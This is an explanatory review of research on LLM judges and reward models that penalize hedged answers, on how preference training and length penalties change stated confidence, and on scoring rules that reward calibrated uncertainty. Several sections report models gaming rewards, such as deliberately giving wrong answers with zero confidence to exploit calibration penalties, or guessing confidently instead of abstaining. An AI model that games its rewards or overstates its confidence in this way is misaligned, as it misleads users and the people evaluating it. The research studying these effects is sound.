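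Invented citations in the wrong answer misled the same judges much more than a confident tone did. With these citations, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges on 351 pairs of responses, using people's preferences as the standard. They rewrote the worse response to be more assertive and the better one to be less so, then measured the share of each judge's correct choices that became incorrect. It was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 35.3% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures include some random variation, because changes from incorrect to correct are not counted against them.

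Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, had the highest figure, at 68.4%. The other three judges trained to give verdicts in text ranged from 26.3% to 45.5%, and seven reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%. Training a model to grade therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore tone. Small size doesn't fully explain the result, since the steadiest reward models were about as small as Prometheus-7B.

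#### Text with no single right answer

Wording still affects newer judges when they score overall quality. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model scored the confident ones higher. An employer might want a candidate who sounds sure, so favoring confidence here isn't as clearly mistaken as rejecting a correct factual answer.

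For *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a less confident version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Several models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. They consistently gave the confident versions higher scores.

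The versions differ mostly in their hedges. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the unconfident ones 13.6. Strengtheners changed much less, from 1.9 in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the unconfident ones. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed both kinds of marker in each rewrite, so comparing the confident and unconfident versions can't show how much of the preference came from each.

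Some of the preference for confident wording may be fair. In one example, a method "that perturbs a research paper" becomes one "intended to perturb" it. The second phrase leaves open whether the method works, and a reviewer could reasonably think less of a paper that claims less. To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers scored their factual consistency with the originals. The unconfident versions scored lowest, at 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedges and strengtheners raised the unconfident versions' score to 0.935, which suggests that these markers caused some of the gap but not all.

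### Telling the judge to ignore the wording

In the EMBER study, Llama-3-70B's accuracy as a judge dropped by 16.5 points when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain. Warning it that "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" reduced the drop only to 14.2 points, while asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop to 7.7 points.

In pointwise grading, accuracy on GPT-4's hedged right answers dropped by 3.0 points with the original prompt, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers describe both the warning and the reasoning as improving robustness, but both made the drop larger for these answers. Reasoning may have made the judge more likely to take a phrase like "I cannot provide a definitive answer" literally.

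Yin and colleagues had more success with a longer warning, which told the judge not to favor emphatic language and not to penalize phrases like "I think". Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 92.8% to 96.4% for Gemma 4 26B, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 99.0%. Having the judge review its own first verdict for bias gave similar results.

The test was bound to make the warning look effective, however, because the emphatic answer was wrong in every pair. A judge that marked down emphatic answers would score better even if it no longer checked the facts. Testing whether the warning makes judges fairer would also require pairs in which the emphatic answer is right.

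## How reward models penalize hedges and what training on them produces

A reward model takes no instructions, so a developer can't tell it to ignore an answer's wording. Most reward models that researchers have tested score a hedged answer much lower than the same answer without the hedge. This penalty looks far larger than the slight bias against hedges in the preference data. Its effect on the models that developers then train is less clear. In two experiments, ordinary preference training left a model's stated confidence roughly unchanged.

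### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for epistemic markers. Two came from OpenAI (one compares summaries), one came from Anthropic, and one was synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, respectively.

Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these figures imply that a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time, and a text with a strengthener about 48%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones.

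Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. The data are consistent with that, but hedged answers are also more likely to be wrong, so raters may have rejected them for their errors rather than their hedges. Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If every comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one and hedges appeared at those rates, raters who ignored hedges and picked the right answer just 58% of the time would produce the same 12% excess of hedges among rejected texts.

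However, text length could hide some dislike of hedges among raters. Longer texts have more room for hedges, so if raters favored longer texts, they would have chosen some hedged ones for their length. Counting words in chosen and rejected texts can't separate the two influences.

### An early reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with responses made from 30 common openings. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

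For the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings, the usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices gives a 99.7% chance that a rater picks the plain one. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. Even if "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, that corresponds to a gap of only about 0.2 points.

The scores probably exaggerate the penalty, though, because the responses were only sentence openings. The reward model scored "I think it's" with no city after it. Its training data contained complete responses, so a fragment may get a strange score for reasons unrelated to hedging.

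Strengtheners also scored below plain openings, and that 3.2-point gap was larger than the 2.7-point gap between strengtheners and hedges. A language model trained on these scores should learn to leave out both kinds of marker. The scores would favor writing "I'm certain" only if the prompt required a marker, since strengtheners scored higher than hedges.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

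Fein and colleagues ran a better test, using complete answers and changing only the opening words. The plain version began "The answer is…" and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (school arithmetic problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BigBench (various reasoning tasks), and PlausibleQA (factual questions with wrong answers chosen to be believable). The table shows averages over the four datasets, weighted equally. The accuracies for plain right answers were calculated from the other published figures.

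| Reward model | Plain wrong answer beats hedged wrong answer | Plain right answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 66.4% | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 94.8% | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87.5% | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 94.7% | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |

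All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge, whereas a good grader would score it lower. When the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from about 66% to 44%, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance.

Skywork-Llama-8B had the top score on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, when Fein and colleagues tested it. It still scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged right one more than half the time. So a high benchmark score doesn't mean that a reward model handles hedges well.

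Of the five models, the OpenAssistant model penalized hedges the least. With complete answers, it preferred the plain wrong version in about two-thirds of pairs, a much milder result than expected from the sentence openings. But when both answers were plain, it did no better than chance at picking the right one, so it had little accuracy to lose.

#### Whether the reward model knows the answer

A preference for plain answers makes sense only when the grader judges those answers to be right. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models followed this rule by splitting the questions into two groups: those where the model ranked the plain right answer above the wrong one, and those where it didn't.

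Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedges about as often whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 98% of the time when its ranking was correct and 94% of the time when it was wrong.

AllenAI's reward model did much better on PlausibleQA. It preferred the plain right answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 24% of the time when it hadn't. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 63% of the time. In the other 19 combinations of reward model and dataset, this figure never exceeded half. On arithmetic, the same reward model preferred the hedged wrong answer 6% of the time. A reward model can therefore handle hedges well in one subject and badly in another.

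#### What the test leaves open

Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, which expresses doubt twice. A milder phrase such as "I think" might lower the score less. They also didn't test a more confident version, so their results don't show whether "I'm certain" raises or lowers the score.

Some of the hedging penalty could be a penalty for extra words, because the hedge also makes a short answer noticeably longer. In a separate test, the four newer reward models were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the right answer was wordy. The OpenAssistant model strongly preferred wordy answers in the same test, which could partly explain why its hedging penalty was so small. The comparison is loose, because those wordy answers were about 300 words longer and the hedge adds only seven. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length as the hedge, such as "In response to the question you asked", would test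 whether the extra words matter.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to find the hedging penalty inside the reward models and remove it. A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its last step turns that list into a score. If activations for hedged and plain answers differ systematically, the average difference between them gives a direction that represents hedging.

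They computed this direction from pairs with the same question and answer:

d = average activation of hedged answers − average activation of plain answers

p = d ÷ (length of d)

They then took any new activation h and subtracted the part of it that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activation points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. They used α = 1, which removes all of it. This requires no retraining and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

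The average accuracy drop from hedging the right answer fell from a range of 9.4 to 30.6 points to a range of −3.6 to 1.8 points, where a negative figure means that hedging improved accuracy.

In the usual reward model design, removing the direction is guaranteed to eliminate the average hedging penalty on the pairs used to find it. The last step of such a model is a weighted sum, so the score is w·h for some fixed list of weights w. The average penalty on those pairs is then w·d, up to its sign, where d is the average difference in h within a pair. Removing the direction turns d into d − (p·d)p, which is zero because p is the unit vector along d. The test questions were new but came from the same datasets and used the same hedge, so a similar result was likely.

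The better evidence about the cause is the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2 after the hedging direction was removed. For the four newer models, it changed by less than one point. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already low. If the reward models had needed the hedging direction to recognize good answers, removing it should have reduced their accuracy more.

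Their remaining preferences also became more sensible. After the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain right answer 65% of the time when it could rank the answers correctly and 39% when it couldn't, compared with 98% and 94% before. Whether the answer was right had already been affecting the hedge's score, but the general penalty for hedging was much larger. This suggests that the penalty is mostly a simple reaction to the wording rather than a judgment about each answer.

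The direction also seems to represent more than one phrase. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench2 in which removing the direction changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty each response expressed from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

These results don't show where the reward models learned to penalize hedges. The penalty could come from raters who dislike hedges, from raters who dislike the wrong answers that hedges often accompany, or from the language models that developers turned into reward models. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train reward models on preference data with the hedges deliberately balanced.

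### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, and included a prompt explaining the scale. They chose the scores at random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high.

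When two copies of a response differed only in this confidence number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with high confidence, whether the response was the good or bad one in the original pair. When the good response had a low number and the bad one a high number, the reward models scored the bad one higher much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues compared answers with high confidence scores to copies with low ones, but not to copies with no score under the same prompt. Their results therefore can't show whether reward models reward high scores or penalize low ones. This matters because the OpenAssistant model also penalized verbal expressions of certainty.

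Fein and colleagues repeated the idea with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and tested whether the label a reward model preferred for the right answer was related to its ability to pick out that answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and zero for the OpenAssistant model, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best reward models could therefore somewhat distinguish when high confidence was appropriate.

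Removing the directions for these labels had mixed results. It raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the directions left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. That model's directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias, so a developer can't assume that everything a reward model has learned about confidence is a mistake.

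### Comparing models before and after preference training

If reward models penalize hedges, the language models trained on their scores should hedge less. The earliest evidence for this comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared three finished models from the GPT-3 family: davinci, which had learned only to continue text; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained on example responses; and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the third did the reverse. The LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal from base to chat versions.

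The GPT-3 comparison is more useful than the LLaMA-2 one because it includes a model from the middle stage, after training on example responses but before RLHF. Meta had trained the LLaMA-2 chat models on example responses as well as with RLHF, so either kind of training could have caused the change. The GPT-3 models may still have differed in ways other than RLHF, and there is only one model at each stage.

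The prompts probably explain why RLHF produced strengtheners even though neither the raters nor the OpenAssistant reward model preferred them to plain text. Zhou and colleagues mostly asked the models to express their certainty, which left a choice between a strengthener and a hedge, and hedges score lower. With a bare exam prompt, the models in the main study hardly used markers. Both results are what one would expect from a penalty on hedges with no bonus for certainty. However, OpenAI and Meta did not use the OpenAssistant reward model, so this explanation assumes that theirs had similar preferences.

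Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because Cohere had also trained Command 52B, the least assertive model, on preference scores. That training did not include RLHF's repeated scoring of the model's own new responses.

Instructions about style also affected Llama 2 more, and it could be cautious without any. When asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that doing so at home "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and suggested buying some. Its answers were therefore more assertive on average, but they varied a good deal.

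Leng and colleagues compared two more pairs of models by asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The versions with preference training gave mostly high ratings, while the earlier versions gave a wider range. These pairs are more closely matched than those in the other comparisons because both models in each pair share a starting model. But a model that answers more questions correctly should also be more confident, so higher confidence does not necessarily mean more overconfidence.

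### Training with and without requests for confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained models themselves, which let them change one thing at a time. They started with versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B that had learned from example responses but not gone through RLHF. They trained these on about 20,000 prompts with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

In the ordinary version, none of the added instructions asked for a confidence score. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the ordinary reward model scored the responses. A third version used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, which Leng and colleagues had trained further to score good responses higher when they stated high confidence and bad responses higher when they stated low confidence.

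The table gives the calibration error for Llama3-8B, in percentage points, when it answered without reasoning first. Lower is better.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Same requests, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
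| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Counting objects (BigBench) | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

Leng and colleagues summarize ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but it improved Llama3-8B's calibration on four of the six question sets, and on five when the model reasoned step by step. It changed Mistral-7B's calibration little.

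Calibration worsened more consistently when the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, Llama3-8B's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 93% before PPO, 94% after ordinary PPO and nearly 100% after PPO with confidence requests. Its stated confidence also lost most of its value for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

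This makes sense if a model learns to inflate its stated confidence only when the reward model scores it. In ordinary PPO, the model rarely wrote "Confidence: 9", so the reward model's bias toward high numbers had little effect. Once some prompts called for a confidence number, the model could raise its reward by always giving a high one.

Switching to the corrected reward model while keeping the prompts the same lowered the calibration error on all six sets. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model's preferences about confidence carry over to the model it trains. However, it only covers confidence stated as a number, so a developer whose prompts never ask for one might not see the effect.

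### A length penalty that worsened overconfidence

Reward models often favor long responses, so developers sometimes subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when developers do this, and found that stated confidence can also rise.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already taught to follow instructions, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. This is the one whose accuracy fell by 27.1 points when Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer. For each prompt, the language model wrote four responses. The score for each was

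score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

With λ = 8, every 100 tokens lower the score by 8 points. The researchers trained four copies of the model at each of three settings (λ = 0, 4 and 8), then asked each copy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | No length penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
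| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, but it made the model more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction, but most were small enough to be due to chance.

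Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 with the larger one. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the other 4. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another. When the model can no longer raise its score by writing more, training favors other features that this reward model scores highly, including confident wording. Shortening a response also tends to remove hedges. But they did not measure whether the model hedged less or whether confident responses scored higher during training.

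A length penalty may be a simpler explanation, because it lowers the score for every word, including hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so at λ = 8 it lowers the score by about 0.7 points even if the reward model doesn't penalize hedges. Repeating the experiment after removing the hedging direction from the reward model could show which cause matters more. If confidence still rose, the reward model's penalty on hedges would not be the explanation.

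Neither account explains the loss of accuracy very well. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the penalized models declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, although they consider this unlikely. They cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of penalty with other models and found overly cautious refusals. A length penalty may therefore have different side effects with different models.

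#### No rise without the penalty

In the runs without a length penalty, the model trained for 600 steps against a reward model that strongly penalizes hedges, but its stated confidence barely changed, from 81% to 80%. Its accuracy and AUROC also stayed about the same. This counts against the claim that preference training always makes models overconfident.

It also fits Leng and colleagues' finding that ordinary PPO barely changed Llama3-8B's stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues likewise trained on general prompts and asked for a probability only in the test. In both experiments, the reward model rarely had a confidence number to score.

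The result has other possible explanations. Six hundred steps is short compared with commercial training, and Lamparth and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights. The model was also overconfident from the start, with 81% confidence and 56% accuracy. Meta's own training may already have produced whatever overconfidence RLHF tends to cause, leaving little for another round to add.

A stated probability also differs from a hedge. The model could have stopped writing "I think" in its ordinary responses and still said "80%" when asked for a number. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that training would cause this kind of change, but their study tested only reward models, and Lamparth and colleagues did not count hedges. Counting hedges in ordinary responses before and after training, once with the original reward model and once with its hedging direction removed, would test whether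 the reward model's penalty causes the model to drop them.

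## What is lost when graders mark hedged answers down

A grader who marks hedged answers down rejects some correct answers and gives models a reason to stop hedging. This may or may not lower the grader's own accuracy, depending on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. The incentive is harder to justify, because a model graded by a judge like GPT-4o would score higher by leaving out the hedge, however unsure it was. Some scoring rules reward honest hedging, but they only work if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

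### The cost in rejected answers

In the pointwise test from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, GPT-4o graded 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones written by GPT-4. Its acceptance rates work out to these counts:

| | All plain | All hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 782 | 622 |
| Right answers rejected | 62 | 222 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 128 | 138 |
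| Judge's accuracy | 91% | 76% |

Hedging every answer cuts the judge's accuracy by 15 points. The share of rejected answers that are right rises from about a third to 62%, while the share of accepted answers that are right rises only from 96.6% to 97.2%.

A benchmark usually reports the share of answers that the judge accepts. Here that share falls from 81% to 64%, although GPT-4's true accuracy is 84% in both cases. Real models hedge much less. If GPT-4 had hedged as often as the five models that Sadi and colleagues studied (11.1% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones), its score would have dropped by about two points, which could still change the ranking of closely matched models.

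### When the penalty would help

Hedges made GPT-4o 19.0 points less accurate on right answers and 6.5 points more accurate on wrong ones. If a share w of the hedged answers is wrong, the penalty improves overall accuracy only when

6.5w > 19.0(1 − w), or w > 19.0 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 0.75.

So about three quarters of the hedged answers would have to be wrong for the penalty to break even. The penalty was milder for the Bing chatbot's answers (6.6 points lost and 5.2 gained), where the break-even point is 56%.

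Models hedge more when they are wrong, but perhaps not enough to justify the harsher penalty. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time in Sadi and colleagues' data and 68% in Zhou and colleagues'. Even in *Don't Pick a Winner*, where a trained network decided which notes to hedge, the most doubtful statements were wrong only 70% to 72% of the time. All of these figures fall between the 56% and 75% thresholds.

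This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but often they aren't. In the table, the judge rejects 160 more right answers to accept ten fewer wrong ones. That trade makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer is about 16 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which might be true for drug doses but is very unlikely for trivia.

### What the grades reward

Now take the side of the model that is being graded. Suppose it has an answer that is right with probability p, and can give it plainly or with a hedge. Its chances of passing GPT-4o are

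plain: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p) = 0.179 + 0.748p

hedged: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p) = 0.114 + 0.623p

A plain answer's advantage over a hedged one is 0.065 + 0.125p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The advantage ranges from 6.5 points when the model is certainly wrong to 19 points when it is certainly right, so a model trained to maximize these grades would learn never to hedge. The same holds for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo as graders of GPT-4's answers, because they accepted both right and wrong answers less often when the answers were hedged. The published figures for GPT-4-turbo show the reverse, although its columns appear to be swapped.

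Training doesn't always produce what the grades reward. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary preference training barely changed the confidence models stated when asked, although neither group counted hedges. The calculation shows which behavior the grades favor, but not how quickly a model would adopt it.

Removing the judge's bias would solve only half the problem, since grading on correctness alone still gives a model no reason to hedge.

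### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

The incentive is worse when the alternative is giving no answer at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep producing hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. The paper compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. "I don't know" always scores zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score, even a guess at somebody's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

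Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to give a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a reply with invented facts.

The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has a good example from SimpleQA, using two OpenAI models:

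| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions and fewer than five more right ones, so deducting even a tenth of a point per error would reverse their order. When the models were told to guess and that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

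#### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) if it answers, which is above zero when p > t. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75% (the 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2), and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. A grader can get the same result by giving zero points for errors and t points for "I don't know".

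Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should include the penalty, so that a model can guess in a quiz and hold back when errors have serious consequences. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two conflicted. Under ordinary scoring, with no penalty mentioned, this safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, from 3 points for Claude to 13 for Grok, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised all four scores.

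The safeguard also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, but in that condition the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so this was a different method. The results under harsher penalties are more informative. At 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

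Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would matter to them. They also leave answers like "I would guess…" to future work, so the threshold rule doesn't determine how to score "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A grader could treat it as an ordinary answer, but then the hedge has no effect on the score. If the grader excuses every hedged error, the model does best by hedging every answer.

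For hedging to be worthwhile only when the model is unsure, a hedge has to cost something when the answer is right and save something when it is wrong. Call the cost d and the saving s. The plain answer is then better when pd > (1 − p)s, or

p > s ÷ (s + d).

If hedging lowered the grade of a right answer by as much as it raised the grade of a wrong one, a model would get the best grade by hedging whenever it was less than 50% sure. GPT-4o's grades give the model no reason to hedge at any confidence level, because a hedge lowers the grade by 0.19 on a right answer and by 0.065 on a wrong one.

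### Scoring a stated confidence

When a model states its confidence as a number, a grader can use a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (q − a)². For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

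p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

However, the Brier score lets a model avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by adding a point for correctness. If q is the model's stated confidence, the reward becomes 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately.

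They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a copy trained on correctness alone, and its calibration error was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six other datasets, the improvement in calibration error was smaller, from 46 points to 21. The reward therefore produced much better confidence estimates with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on the kind of question used in training.

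#### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

If the calibration penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared a range of rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). One doubled the Brier penalty, which changes the honest model's expected reward from p² to p(2p − 1). That is negative when p is below one half, so a model that is 30% sure would score higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Another reward used the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors without limit, so a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model is less than about 65% sure.

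A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, behaved much as this predicts. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed. The questions are harder if the missing passages were relevant.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
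| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model had most to gain from giving up. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same penalty did almost no harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

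#### Rewards that favor over- or underconfidence

Some rewards without this loophole still push a model toward overconfidence, and others push it toward underconfidence. The Brier score is neutral, because overstating confidence by 20 points reduces the expected reward as much as understating it by 20. One alternative that Tan and colleagues tested gives a reward of q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the model's true probability of being right is 70%, saying "90%" reduces its expected reward by 0.13, while saying "50%" reduces it by 0.05, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly should lean toward the lower figure.

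Training that rewards only correctness is at the overconfident end of the range, because stating 100% confidence in a wrong answer carries no penalty. Across three small models and four datasets, stated confidence mostly shifted in the predicted direction as the reward changed. Tan and colleagues attribute the one exception, a single model on one set of math problems, to badly formatted answers.

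These rewards are closely related to the threshold penalties. Suppose a model states its confidence once, and a grader marks it as if it had taken Kalai and colleagues' exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answering whenever its confidence was above t. Averaging the scores equally gives exactly the reward that leans toward underconfidence. Weighting them in proportion to 1 − t, so that high thresholds count less, gives correctness plus Brier. Choosing a reward therefore means deciding which stakes matter most, and a developer who worries mainly about serious errors has good reason to prefer one that discourages overconfidence.

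#### From numbers back to words

A grader can apply the same rule to words by assigning each phrase a probability. For example, a plain answer might count as 95% and "I think" as 60%. Under correctness plus Brier, the model should then use whichever wording is closer to its own probability of being right, so it should hedge when that probability is below 77.5%. The table compares this with simpler ways of scoring hedges.

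| Scoring rule | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's acceptance rates | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.18 | Never hedge |
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hedging makes no difference |
| Penalty for plain errors only | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Always hedge |
| GPT-4o's rates plus 0.1275 for any hedge | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Hedge below 50% |
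| Correctness plus Brier | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.90 | Hedge below 77.5% |

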